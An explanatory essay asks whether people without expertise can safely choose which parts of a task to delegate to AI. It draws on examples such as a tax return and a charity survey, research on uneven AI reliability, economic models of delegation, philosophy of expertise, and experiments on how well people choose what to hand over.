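# Can you delegate part of a task to AI without being expert enough to know which part is safe to delegate?

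## What does it mean to hand part of a task to AI?

Delegating to AI means giving an AI system all or part of a task while a person stays responsible for the result. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce text and code. Many now work as agents, which can also open files, run programs and carry out a job over many steps without a person typing each instruction. People seldom hand over a whole job, so they have to choose which parts to delegate.

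Choosing which part to delegate is easier for someone who knows the work. An accountant has a fair idea which lines of a tax return are routine and which cause trouble. Someone without that background is less able to tell them apart but has more reason to want help. Whether they can delegate safely depends on what they can find out about the AI's work, how much an error would harm them, and how good the AI is.

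### A shop owner's tax return

A woman who owns a small shop and has no training in accounting might use AI to prepare her yearly tax return. The job involves sorting the receipts, adding up the totals, deciding which costs are deductible (meaning the law lets her subtract them from her income before it is taxed), and filling in the form. Each of these is a sub-task, a part of the task that she can give to someone else and whose result goes into the rest.

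The shop owner is a novice, meaning she has little skill in the task at hand, while an expert has a lot. Both words are relative to the task. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company the same data-analysis assignment and rated each one's expertise from a survey of their experience and confidence in seven data-science skills. Senior designers with five to ten years in their role were rated as novices, while some product managers were rated as experts. Skill in using AI is also separate from skill in the task. The shop owner may be very good at writing instructions for a chatbot and still not know what a deductible cost is.

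Checking covers any step she takes to find out whether the AI's output is right before she relies on it. She can redo a sum, compare a figure with the receipt, or ask an accountant. What she can check unaided varies a good deal from one sub-task to the next:

| Sub-task | Can she do it herself? | Can she check the AI's version? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting receipts | Yes, slowly | Mostly, by looking through the piles |
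| Adding totals | Yes | Yes, with a calculator |
| Deciding which costs are deductible | Not reliably | No |
| Filling in the form | In part | She can see that each box has a figure, less easily that it is the right box |

Suppose her sales come to $120,000 and her receipts to $85,000, including $6,000 for running a van. 40% of the van's mileage is private, and the tax rules where she lives let her deduct only the business share, $3,600. The AI has only the receipts, so it deducts the full $6,000. She adds up the receipts again, gets $85,000 again, and confirms the $35,000 profit on the form. The profit should be $37,400, but she checked only the addition, which was correct.

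The riskiest part of the job is deciding whether the van repairs are deductible, which she can't check and may not even have known was a decision. If asked to list the sub-tasks, she might well have named only sorting, adding and filling in, because to a non-expert a receipt for van repairs is obviously a business cost. In that case the AI decides that the repairs are deductible while sorting, when it puts the receipt under "vehicle expenses", and nothing in the finished form shows that it made a decision.

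### Three options for each part

For any sub-task she has three options. She can do it herself, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking.

Doing it herself takes the most time and isn't necessarily safer, because a novice who works out deductions from a government leaflet will make mistakes too, possibly more than the AI would. Delegating and checking saves some of that time, but the protection is only as good as the check. If she can't recognise a wrong deduction, spending an hour reading the AI's list will help her very little. Delegating without checking is the quickest, but it exposes her to the stakes, meaning whatever she loses if an error goes undetected. At a tax rate of 25%, the van costs her $600 in unpaid tax, plus any interest and penalty if the tax office notices.

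The addition is easy to delegate because she can check it with a calculator. Deciding what is deductible is harder. She would do it badly herself, but if she delegates it, she can't check the result and has to trust the AI with the part that matters most. An accountant could check it for her, but she would have to know which receipts to ask about or pay for an opinion on all of them.

In practice, people delegate in finer degrees than these options suggest. Ma and colleagues placed each participant on a five-step scale from an agent working on its own to full human involvement, and participants fell at many points along it. For a single sub-task, though, the coarse options capture most of what matters, which is whether anyone has checked for errors in a way that could find them.

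### Uneven reliability

If the shop owner had hired a bookkeeper who sorted and added four hundred receipts without a mistake, she could have inferred that the bookkeeper was probably careful about deductions too. That inference is much weaker with AI, which tends to do one task well and fail at another that looks similar. People often call this uneven reliability the "jagged frontier", a phrase from an experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues.

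The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* says that one skill often predicts similar skills in humans but not in AI. Its example is a school arithmetic problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190 whatever the size of the kiwis. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse when problems contained an irrelevant detail like this. Those models are old now, and this weakness may well be gone. But hardly anyone would have guessed that such a detail made the problem harder for AI, which is awkward for a person deciding what to delegate.

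Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, try to measure jaggedness. They argue that a model is jagged only by comparison with people. Humans are uneven too, but in ways that other humans are used to, so a model with the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses would count as smooth. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, capping extreme values. The standard deviation of the results across tasks is the model's jaggedness index. A model that is better than people by the same margin on every task, or worse by the same margin, has an index of zero.

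Morris and colleagues use two tests, only to illustrate their method. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above on the mathematics and 0.47 above on the puzzles, for an index of 0.91. Two tests are far too few to describe a model, but the scores do show that a model can become smoother as it improves, which would leave a novice with less work in sorting safe tasks from unsafe ones. They also show that an average can hide a weakness. Across the two tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was about half a standard deviation better than people on average, but anyone who delegated the puzzles because of that average would have chosen badly.

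### How much people delegate now

People now give AI a fair amount of work that they weren't trained to do. Ma and colleagues say that people take on work from outside their own occupation in 16.8% of workplace ChatGPT use, a figure that comes from OpenAI's report *How AI is expanding what people do at work*. OpenAI had analysed more than 800,000 work-related conversations, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Found That AI Is Blurring Career Boundaries* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Turns Every Employee Into a Utility Player* (2026) gave a much higher figure of 43.5%, and 77% for customer experience workers. The figures seem to differ because the 43.5% is a share of only the requests that belong to a particular occupation, which leaves out tasks anybody might ask for, such as tidying up an email. The 16.8% and 43.5% figures agree if about two fifths of all the requests were occupation-specific.

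Occupation is a rough measure of skill. A marketing manager who used to keep books counts as working outside her occupation when she asks about a balance sheet. The figures also come from one company's analysis of its own customers.

OpenAI followed up in September with *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), based on more than 1.5 million messages that US users sent between April and July. According to *OpenAI最新研究* (2026), by the Chinese financial news service 财联社 (Cailianshe), prompts for work from another occupation were slightly shorter, contained more background and examples, and asked the AI somewhat more often to check or verify something. OpenAI's researchers interpret this as borrowing expertise: the users described the situation and wanted the AI to deal with it, whereas someone trying to learn the skill would have asked how to do it. Borrowing expertise in this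 way is delegation by novices, or something close to it.

Workers who use AI for a task outside their occupation also tend to use it for that task again. Those who had done so in one month had a 23.6% chance of doing so the next month, against 8.4% for similar workers with no such use on record. 财联社 also reports that, among some 6,200 workers, out-of-occupation tasks they had tried before rose from 13.1% of AI work activity in April to 25.9% in July. The month-to-month comparison is better evidence, because part of this rise may occur simply because more tasks count as already tried as a worker's record gets longer.

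### Longer tasks, fewer places to step in

Meanwhile, the pieces of work that people can hand to AI have grown. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this with the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. When METR introduced the measure in early 2025, leading models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

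METR's tasks are largely software tasks, so a time horizon doesn't carry over directly to a tax return. The horizon is also based on a 50% success rate, and a shop owner would want something nearer 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because, as its question-and-answer page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

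A 50% success rate can also mean different things to someone deciding what to delegate. Among tasks as long as its time horizon, a model might always succeed at half and always fail at the rest. A person who can tell which tasks are which could then delegate only the ones it will get right, without risk. If the model instead has an even chance on every task, expertise doesn't help anyone choose in advance, and they have to check the results. Actual models are presumably somewhere in between.

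People are handing longer tasks to AI. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside the original audience of software developers. Over the same period, the share of individual users who submitted at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.

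The length of a delegated task matters because it affects how much of the work the person sees. With an ordinary chatbot, the shop owner pastes in her receipts and gets back a sorted list, then asks for totals, then asks about the form. She sees each answer before she uses it in the next step, and at any of those points she might notice the van. An agent takes the folder of receipts and returns a completed form. It makes the same decisions along the way, but she sees them only if she looks in its working files. A longer task also involves more decisions to check. An agent that classified 99% of 400 receipts correctly would get four wrong, and the form would still look finished.

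The design of the software adds to this. Ma and colleagues note that current agents make it increasingly easy to waive approvals and suppress interruptions, and some of their participants struggled to keep up with what the agents produced. One said that when the agent wrote a lot of code at once, it was difficult to read through and understand, let alone fix. Even an experienced data scientist, who handed the whole assignment to several agents and didn't look at their intermediate work, ran out of time before reviewing the results.

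The shop owner doesn't have to work this way. She can tell the agent to stop after sorting the receipts and show her how it sorted them, or to list every receipt it was unsure about. But to choose a useful place to stop, she'd need some idea that the errors in her return are likely to be in the deductions rather than the sums.

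## Why would safe delegation require expertise?

The shop owner's difficulty can arise in any task that a novice wants to share with an AI. Set out as an argument, it has three premises:

1. Delegating part of a task safely means giving away only parts where the loss from uncaught errors is acceptable.
2. Doing this other than by luck requires knowing, or being able to work out, which parts those are.
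3. Only skill in the task supplies that knowledge.

If all three are true, a novice can delegate part of a task safely only by luck.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, and it doesn't require the AI to be right every time. The expected loss from delegating a part is roughly the chance that the AI gets it wrong, times the chance that nobody catches the error, times what the error costs. If the AI fails one time in ten, a check catches half the failures and each uncaught one costs $100, the expected loss is $5, which many people would accept to save an hour. A one in 10,000 chance of losing $50,000 also has an expected loss of $5, but many people would refuse it. Whether a risk is acceptable therefore depends on the person as well as the expected loss.

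Premise 2 needs a generous reading, in which the knowledge can belong to someone other than the novice, as long as the novice has some reason to think that someone has it. People who walk across a bridge usually know nothing about engineering, but nobody would say they got across by luck, because engineers designed the bridge and inspectors checked it. A novice who used an AI for a certain kind of work would be in much the same position if an employer had thoroughly tested the AI on that kind of work.

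People who write about AI at work tend to assert premise 3 outright. *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis* (2026) states that evaluating AI-built spreadsheets requires expertise and that a beginner might have to take the results on trust. Premise 3 is also the weakest of the three, partly because "that knowledge" covers several different things.

### What a delegator needs to know

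Suppose a woman at a small charity has no training in statistics and wants to know the average income of its clients. She has 500 survey forms. On 400 of them, the clients gave their incomes, which average $20,000. The other 100 clients left the question blank. She asks an AI to tidy the data into a spreadsheet and plans to work out the average herself.

To divide the job well, the charity worker needs to know how good she is at each part. In *Knowing What You Handed Over*, Cowell (2026) argues that dividing work between a person and a machine requires a realistic view of one's own ability and the AI's, and warns that people don't notice when they misjudge the split. Knowing what one does and doesn't know is called metaknowledge, and a novice can have it. The charity worker may be right that she can calculate an average but can't run a regression.

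She also needs to know how good the AI is at tidying this sort of data, and skill in the task helps with that less than premise 3 implies. A statistician who has never used the AI knows which steps people find hard, but AI's abilities are so uneven that this is a poor guide to which steps the AI will get wrong. The statistician's advantage comes mostly afterwards, when she checks the spreadsheet and notices that something is wrong.

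A novice often knows the consequences of an error better than any expert. The charity worker knows whether the figure is going into a grant application or is only to satisfy her own curiosity. But a novice can also be unaware of the consequences, like someone who has never heard of the penalty for paying tax late.

Finally, the person delegating has to judge how the parts depend on each other, and a lack of skill hurts most here. Suppose the AI enters a zero wherever a client left the income blank. The charity worker averages the column and gets $16,000. Her arithmetic is correct and the spreadsheet looks tidy, but the figure is $4,000 too low. To prevent this, she would have needed to know that how blanks are treated affects the average.

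### Splitting a task or handing over all of it

If the AI had done the whole job, it might well have left the zeros out of the average, because it had entered them itself. Entering zeros does no harm if whoever does the next step knows what they stand for. The error came from dividing the work without making each party's assumptions clear to the other. So a person who delegates part of a task sometimes needs to know more than one who delegates all of it, because she has to make sure the parts fit together.

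Manufacturers have the same problem with suppliers. *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm* (Brusoni, 2001) uses the history of aircraft engine control systems to explain why firms know more than they need for what they make themselves. The technologies inside an engine develop at different speeds, and the parts affect each other in ways nobody can fully predict, so a firm that buys components still has to understand them to fit them together. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (Spinellis, 2026) describes what happened when Boeing kept too little of that knowledge for its 787 airliner. Boeing expected suppliers around the world to deliver large sections of the aircraft already assembled. The programme ran nearly three years late and billions of dollars over budget, and Boeing found it harder to see and fix problems at their source. Boeing was also trying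 many other new things on the 787, so outsourcing doesn't explain all of the delay.

Handing over everything is also risky. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) presents an economic model in which a worker can let an AI run several steps in a row and check only the final output. This saves time, but the AI has to get every step right. If it gets each of three steps right 90% of the time and failures are independent, the whole run comes out right about 73% of the time.

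A novice may prefer to let the AI finish the whole task before checking its work, because the final output is often the only one she can judge. Somebody who can't program can see whether a website takes a payment, but she would learn little from reading the design of its database. Stopping the AI after every step would give her more chances to catch errors, but it wouldn't make her better at recognising them. Checking only the finished product works if the faults are visible there, but she could miss that a website that takes payments correctly also leaks the card numbers.

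One novice whom Ma and colleagues observed, a senior designer, didn't try to split the data-analysis assignment. The designer sent only two prompts during the session. One contained the full brief and asked for a plan to fulfil it, and the other asked whether the prototype included all of the requirements. The session scored 100% for completeness and 0% for the designer's understanding. The four participants who steered the method by hand and gave critical guidance when reviewing the work were all experts. Ma and colleagues summarize this as "experts decide, novices approve". With 20 participants, the pattern is only suggestive, and at least one expert was as hands-off as any novice.

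### Asking the AI which parts to give it

The designer's second prompt asked the AI to judge its own work. A novice could also ask the AI, before delegating anything, which parts of the job it can be trusted with. This seems sensible, and the AI will probably give an articulate and reasonable answer.

Working out which parts are safe to delegate is part of the task, so a novice who asks the AI to do it has delegated that too. She can rely on the answer only if the AI is good at that kind of judgement, and she doesn't know whether it is. If she asks the AI how well it judges its own abilities, she needs a reason to believe that answer too. However many times she asks, she needs evidence from outside the conversation to trust each answer. This problem also arises in practice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an AI sometimes split a problem into parts, answered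 every part with at least 90% confidence, passed none to a human, and still got the final answer wrong.

The regress stops once the novice has some evidence besides what the AI says about itself. If independent testers had found that an AI flags 95% of its mistakes in a certain kind of work, a novice could make good use of the flags without understanding any of them. So asking the AI can be useful, as long as its opinion of itself isn't her only reason to trust it.

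The regress also arises when people delegate to other people. A driver faces it when asking a mechanic whether he is good at repairing gearboxes, yet drivers still get their gearboxes repaired.

### Surgeons and subordinates

Delegation can be safe even when the person delegating has no skill in the task. Most surgical patients couldn't perform any part of their operation or tell good work from bad by looking at the scar. Surgery is close to what economists call a credence good, one whose quality the buyer can't judge even after receiving it. But patients have other grounds for confidence, such as the surgeon's licence, a family doctor's recommendation, and the hospital's records of what happened to earlier patients.

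Managers are in a similar position with their staff. Spinellis points out that a capable subordinate may know more about a task than the manager who delegates it, which is often the reason for delegating. But he says managers shouldn't delegate when they can't evaluate the result. This condition is weaker than premise 3, since people can often evaluate work they couldn't produce. For AI agents he relaxes it further, warning against giving them important work whose quality nobody in the organisation can assess, so the person delegating can rely on a colleague's judgement.

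Spinellis describes the 1995 collapse of Barings Bank, where Nick Leeson, a trader, effectively controlled both the trading and the back office that handled its paperwork. Leeson hid his losses until they destroyed the bank. According to Spinellis, the inquiry found that management had failed to understand the activity, separate duties, set up controls and act on warnings. Understanding the activity takes knowledge of trading, but a manager who had never made a trade could have separated the duties by putting someone else in charge of the back office. Knowing that duties need separating is also a kind of expertise, but it is expertise in management, and it carries over from one kind of work to another.

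These cases count heavily against premise 3 as a claim about delegation in general, but less when someone wants to delegate part of a task to an AI. A patient hands over the whole operation, so he never has to combine his own work with the surgeon's. People also have a lifetime of practice at judging other people. Spinellis says that we have learned to recognise evasion, inexperience and poor judgement in humans, but not fabricated evidence or fluent reasoning built on a false premise. A firm also trains an employee and extends her responsibilities gradually, whereas anyone can give an AI agent a full day's work as soon as they start using it.

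### How a novice can choose an expert

A novice may be able to judge an expert by licences and recommendations, without assessing the work itself. Philosophers have long questioned whether this is possible. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. In the 1980s, the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind.

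Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, set out to show that a novice can choose between two experts who disagree without expertise of her own, even if she has no time or ability to acquire it. He listed five kinds of evidence she could use: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), signs of bias, and past track records. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, went through the same list and replied that using such evidence well also takes expertise.

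Goldman accepts that a novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. But he thinks the novice can notice that one expert has an answer to every objection and the other doesn't, and infer that the first probably knows more. Levy objects that a well-prepared debater will have an answer to everything whether or not he is right. That objection seems even stronger for language models, which can produce a fluent reply to nearly anything.

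Goldman uses probability theory to show that agreement between experts adds evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose a novice starts with even odds on a claim, and an expert who is right nine times in ten endorses it. Her confidence should rise to 90%. If a second, equally reliable expert independently reaches the same view, it should rise to almost 99%. But if the second expert is equally likely to follow the first whether the claim is true or false, her confidence should stay at 90%, and a hundred more such followers wouldn't change it. Levy adds that scientists routinely and properly depend on each other, and that only someone who knows the field can tell healthy dependence from herding. A novice who asks a second AI to confirm the first one's answer should also question whether their agreement is independent, since two models trained on much the same text may make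 the same mistakes.

Credentials and biases can be hard for a novice to judge, though they look easier. Levy argues that a novice who relies on credentials must still work out which institutions deserve trust, and in long-running disputes both sides include people with excellent credentials. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But the two sides in these disputes also accuse each other of having something to gain, and judging whose incentives do more damage takes inside knowledge.

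Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise, because a novice who can't check a claim now may be able to check it later. Ordinary people today can't say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Similarly, a driver who couldn't diagnose her car's problem can tell that it runs after the mechanic has worked on it. If someone repeatedly gets such things right, and there were too many possible answers for guessing to work, a novice can conclude that the person has expertise.

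Levy doesn't dispute that this helps people choose between mechanics, but he points out that it covers little. If new brake pads work well, that is evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not good evidence that the old ones needed replacing. His other example has aged less well. He says he can easily tell whether ChatGPT is working, because when it breaks down it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. But the failures that matter to a delegator look like success, such as a column of zeros in a tidy spreadsheet.

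Levy concludes that people use this sort of evidence to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university comes to trust the people it hires. If she was wrong about the university, she will be wrong about them too, and checking more conscientiously won't correct the mistake.

His main targets are disputes like the one over climate change, where well-funded parties work to make the evidence hard to interpret. A person wondering whether an AI can tidy a spreadsheet doesn't usually face that problem, and he allows that the criteria do help in ordinary cases. Goldman's qualified optimism fits AI delegation better in this respect. But trust based on old cases extends to new ones only if they are alike in the way that matters, and AI's performance is so uneven that a novice can't assume they are.

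### Passing on the problems one can't solve

Economists have a standard model of how people share work with those who know more, which Luis Garicano published in 2000. As *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) describes it, problems vary in difficulty, and a person solves a problem if her knowledge exceeds its difficulty. Otherwise, she can ask someone who knows more, which takes up that person's time. Firms therefore put less knowledgeable people on routine work and keep the most knowledgeable for the exceptions.

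Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, use a simple model in which difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and experts can solve everything. A worker with knowledge *x* solves the easiest share *x* of the problems and passes the rest to experts. More knowledgeable workers earn higher wages but ask fewer questions. The most profitable level of knowledge is (*k* + 2*w*)*t* / (2*k*), where *w* is the basic wage, *k* sets the extra pay for knowledge and *t* is the expert time each question takes. With the values from one of their illustrations (*k* = 0.8, *w* = 0.25, *t* = 0.8), the firm hires workers who can solve the easiest 65% of problems.

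These workers delegate problems without being experts in them, and every problem gets solved, because a worker always recognises a problem that she can't solve. In the model, nobody ever produces a wrong answer and believes it. The charity worker believed her wrong answer, so she would have passed nothing on.

The workers don't need to recognise hard problems in advance. *The Turing Valley* (2024) explains that much know-how is tacit, meaning that people can't fully put it into words, so a firm can't send each problem straight to whoever is best placed to solve it. Instead, each worker tries a problem and passes it to the next if she can't solve it. Contrary to premise 3, a worker can therefore find out that a problem is beyond her without being expert enough to solve it, but only if she can tell that her attempt has failed.

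When an AI fails, its output often looks finished. Xu and colleagues assume that only someone with expertise in the subject can tell the AI's errors from correct output. In their model, workers must check everything the AI does, and they can check only problems that they could have solved themselves. If the AI handles the easiest 90% of problems, the firm needs workers who can solve at least that 90%.

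How much difference this makes depends on the numbers. Suppose the AI gets 40% of its problems wrong, checking takes half as long as doing the work by hand, and redoing a failed problem takes 80% as long. Cost alone would lead the firm to raise its workers' knowledge from 65% to about 78%, because it now employs fewer workers and can afford better ones. The checking requirement raises that to 90%, so about half of the increase comes from the assumption that checking takes as much knowledge as doing the work.

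Ide and Talamàs start from the same basic model but leave out convincing errors, and they find that an AI that can only give advice helps the least knowledgeable people most. Neither model is evidence for or against premise 3, because each result depends on what the economists assumed about whether people can see errors. Xu and colleagues also find that firms can hire less knowledgeable workers when the AI supports the experts, since that makes expert help cheaper to get. So even when novices can't see the errors, those who can ask an expert are better placed than those working alone.

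### A strong claim and a weak one

People often confuse two versions of the argument. The strong version is that nobody can safely delegate part of a task without skill in that task, except by luck. The weak version is that people need some way to find out which part is safe to delegate, and skill in the task is only one way.

Several writers on delegation lean towards the weak claim. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that tasks that are easy to verify, such as mathematical proofs, allow "trustless" delegation, where nobody has to trust whoever produced the result because a program can check it. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on university mathematics, likewise says that safety depends especially on whether the learner has a bounded way to verify the output, but adds that verification relies more on subject knowledge as tasks become more open-ended.

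The weak claim would be trivial if anything counted as a way of finding out. A check should count only if it is more likely to flag a problem when the AI is wrong than when it is right. Running a program on cases with known answers meets that condition. Asking the AI whether it's sure meets it only if the AI tends to be less sure when it's wrong. Repeating a correct addition, as the shop owner did with her receipts, doesn't meet it.

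Taken literally, the strong claim is false, because a single novice who delegates safely, with good reason to be confident, is enough to refute it. A customer who picks a mechanic by his record of repairs already comes close to being such a case. The claim could still hold for most of the work that novices want to give to AI, at stakes they care about, if nothing else can take the place of expertise there. The weak claim is harder to refute, but it could fail if an AI became so reliable that nobody needed to sort the safe parts of a task from the unsafe ones. People would still need evidence of that reliability, but the evidence would concern the AI as a whole, and a novice could use it about as well as an expert.

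## How well do people choose which work to give to AI?

People usually have to choose what to delegate to an AI before they see what it will do. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) tested how well they make that choice. The main experiment took place in 2018 and used a now outdated AI that could only label photographs. But it is an unusually clear test, because every photograph had a correct label and nobody saw the AI's answer before deciding whether to delegate.

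The researchers recruited 449 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The task had 100 photographs, each with ten possible labels, and people earned five cents for each one they labelled correctly. One group worked alone, while another could delegate any photograph to the classifier and was told its overall accuracy. The researchers later calculated how the reverse arrangement would perform, with the classifier delegating to people, by combining its answers with those of 146 people who had labelled every photograph themselves. In this arrangement, the classifier passed on a photograph whenever its estimated chance of being right fell below 71.7%, the average score of people working alone.

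| Who did the work | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Best possible division between the two | 89.9% |

People scored about two points higher when they could delegate, though the difference may be due to chance. They would have scored higher still if they had delegated every photograph to the AI.

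A second experiment, with 453 people, provides evidence against one possible explanation, that people dislike relying on AI. Participants rated how certain they were about each photograph on a scale from 1 to 4. Some also received a rule to delegate every photograph they rated below 4. They followed it willingly, and delegation rose from 13% of photographs to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7%. When software applied the rule automatically, accuracy reached 77.5%, about the same as the AI alone.

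Fügener and colleagues blame poor metaknowledge, meaning a poor sense of what one does and doesn't know. On photographs that most people got right, participants felt less certain as the photographs got harder. On the 41 hardest, their certainty was almost unrelated to how many people got the photograph right. Participants delegated the photographs they expected to get wrong, but they were often mistaken about which ones those were.

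That explanation is probably right but incomplete, because people's certainty ratings were related to their accuracy. Among the photographs they chose to keep, they were right 43% of the time when they felt least certain and 87% when they felt most certain. If people had got 87% of their kept photographs right under the automatic rule, and the AI had got 77% of the rest, combined accuracy would have been about 84%, but it was 77.5%. The researchers suspect that some participants claimed to be certain so that the software wouldn't take the photograph away. The AI may also have been worse than usual on the photographs that people found hard, which nobody could have learned by examining their own abilities.

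Feedback didn't help either. In a 2021 follow-up, some participants saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after every photograph. They delegated 12.4% of photographs, compared with 12.0% for those who got no feedback, and were no more accurate. But both groups scored only about 54%, far below the 2018 scores, so some participants may not have been trying very hard.

### Professionals who overrate themselves

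Labelling photographs takes no training, so this experiment can't show whether expertise helps people choose. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments that tested people in the field they worked in. In one, 149 German estate agents predicted the asking prices of four flats from eight facts, such as living space and year of construction. They could delegate any flat to an AI, without seeing its prediction. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 10% of the real price.

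The agents expected to be right about 54% of the time but were right 11% of the time. A second group of agents, who had first studied charts of how each fact affected the AI's predictions on average, expected to be right 44% of the time. They delegated 54% of the flats, compared with 41% in the first group. Their average error, counting both delegated and kept flats, was about €184,000, compared with €335,000 in the first group.

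The charts don't seem to have taught the agents to price flats. When agents had to decide on a flat before seeing its details, those who had studied the charts were no more accurate on the flats they kept. The charts changed the agents' opinion of themselves but didn't significantly raise their opinion of the AI. Learning that the AI weighted the facts differently apparently made them wonder whether their own method was sound. So information about an AI can improve people's metaknowledge, meaning their knowledge of their own limits.

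But the AI's average error when it priced every flat was about €114,000, so an agent who delegated every flat would have priced them more accurately than the typical agent who chose carefully which ones to delegate.

In the other experiment, 200 finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers had repaid their loans. People in an earlier test had judged the easier loans correctly 80.5% of the time and the harder ones only 46.2% of the time. Without charts, the finance workers' average confidence was 69.8% on the easier loans and 67.5% on the harder ones, so they felt almost as sure on the harder loans even though their accuracy there was close to chance. With the charts, their average confidence was 66.2% and 61.0%, a better but still small gap.

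It's debatable whether these people were experts at this task. Estate agents normally visit a flat and know the street, and someone who gets 11% of prices right from a list of eight facts is arguably a novice at pricing that way. They still brought their professional confidence to the task, although they lacked the skill to justify it.

Expertise may also improve delegation in some conditions and worsen it in others. In Zhao and Gao's (2025) experiment on managing an investment portfolio, reported in *Experts, Novices, and AI*, expertise led to better delegation when the environment was uncertain and worse delegation when it was predictable. Novices gained more than experts from delegating in the predictable environment, but could lose more from delegating badly in the uncertain one.

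One plausible reading is that the AI is dependable in predictable conditions, where an expert makes results worse by stepping in, while in uncertain conditions the expert has a better idea of when not to trust it. This is encouraging for novices with predictable work, provided they can tell that it is predictable. Someone new to investing may well mistake a quiet month for a safe market.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

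Sometimes the right choice is to admit that you can't do a piece of work and leave it or ask someone, rather than do it yourself or give it to the AI. Garicano's model of the firm depends on workers doing this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still do it when an AI is available. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could answer "I don't know".

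The researchers wanted to see what people do when AI is wrong, so they deliberately chose questions that it would get wrong. The questions were about details that texts on the internet seldom mention, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, invented an answer almost every time. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often got most of the questions right, though all those tested failed on the hardest one. Because the researchers chose the questions this way, the experiments don't measure how often AI is wrong.

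Without AI, and with no money at stake, participants declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment. With AI available, they declined between 1% and 6%. Participants with AI answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for those without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without. Since participants with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, some of them must have missed questions they would have got right alone.

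In three of the experiments, some participants earned ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. Paying for accuracy helped a little. In the experiment that reminded people of the payments before every question, paid participants asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without payments. They answered 16% of questions correctly instead of 11%, and declined to answer 8% instead of 2%. People who had the same payments but no AI declined to answer 41% of questions.

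Under these payments, answering is worthwhile only for someone with a better than even chance of being right. Over the six questions, people without AI lost about three cents and people with AI lost about 36 cents. These amounts are tiny, and a larger penalty might have made people more careful. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected AI to weaken the payments' effect on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but found no sign of that. The payments made people slightly more willing to say it, with or without AI. Having AI made people much less willing, even when they were paid.

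The participants' behavior was understandable. Nobody warned them about the AI, they never learned which answers were wrong, and most people are used to chatbots that usually get simple facts right. No one has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right, but they would lose much less by doing so.

People could still have done better in two ways. Someone who had seen *Momo* might remember the turtle. Even without any knowledge of films, someone who knew that language models learn mostly from text might guess that few people had written down its colour.

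People also can't always choose whether to consult the AI. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does above the results in many search engines. People without payments then declined only 1% of the questions.

### Guessing from one task to the next

People can't try an AI on everything before using it, so they have to generalise from the few things they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such generalisations. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, they didn't revise it. A right answer about a television sitcom, for instance, would tell them little about the AI's arithmetic. Wrong answers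 changed their minds more often than right ones.

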